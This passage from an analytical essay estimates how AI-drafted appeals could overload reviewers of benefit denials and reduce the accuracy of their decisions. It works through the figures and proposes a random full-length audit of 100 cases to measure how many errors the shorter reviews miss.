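The figures in the third row hold only if reviewers can keep up with the extra appeals. If they used to spend an hour on each of 176 appeals and get no extra staff, they will have about eight minutes for each of 1,260. Suppose in eight minutes they catch only 30% of the wrong denials and mistakenly overturn 5% of the right ones. They would make 72 real corrections, hardly more than the 70 they made when people appealed without AI, and 51 mistaken reversals, so the record would be larger but much less reliable.

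AI also weakens any filter that relies on effort. A chatbot could fill in a form like the one on Reddit within seconds. Reviewers could then tell little about the strength of a case from a good letter, and would have to depend more on evidence that a chatbot can't produce, such as a payslip or a doctor's records.

An agency with too many appeals could still learn from them by spending the full hour on a random 100 of the 1,260. Comparing the results with the eight-minute reviews of the same cases would show how many errors the shorter reviews missed, and whether they missed more in B.
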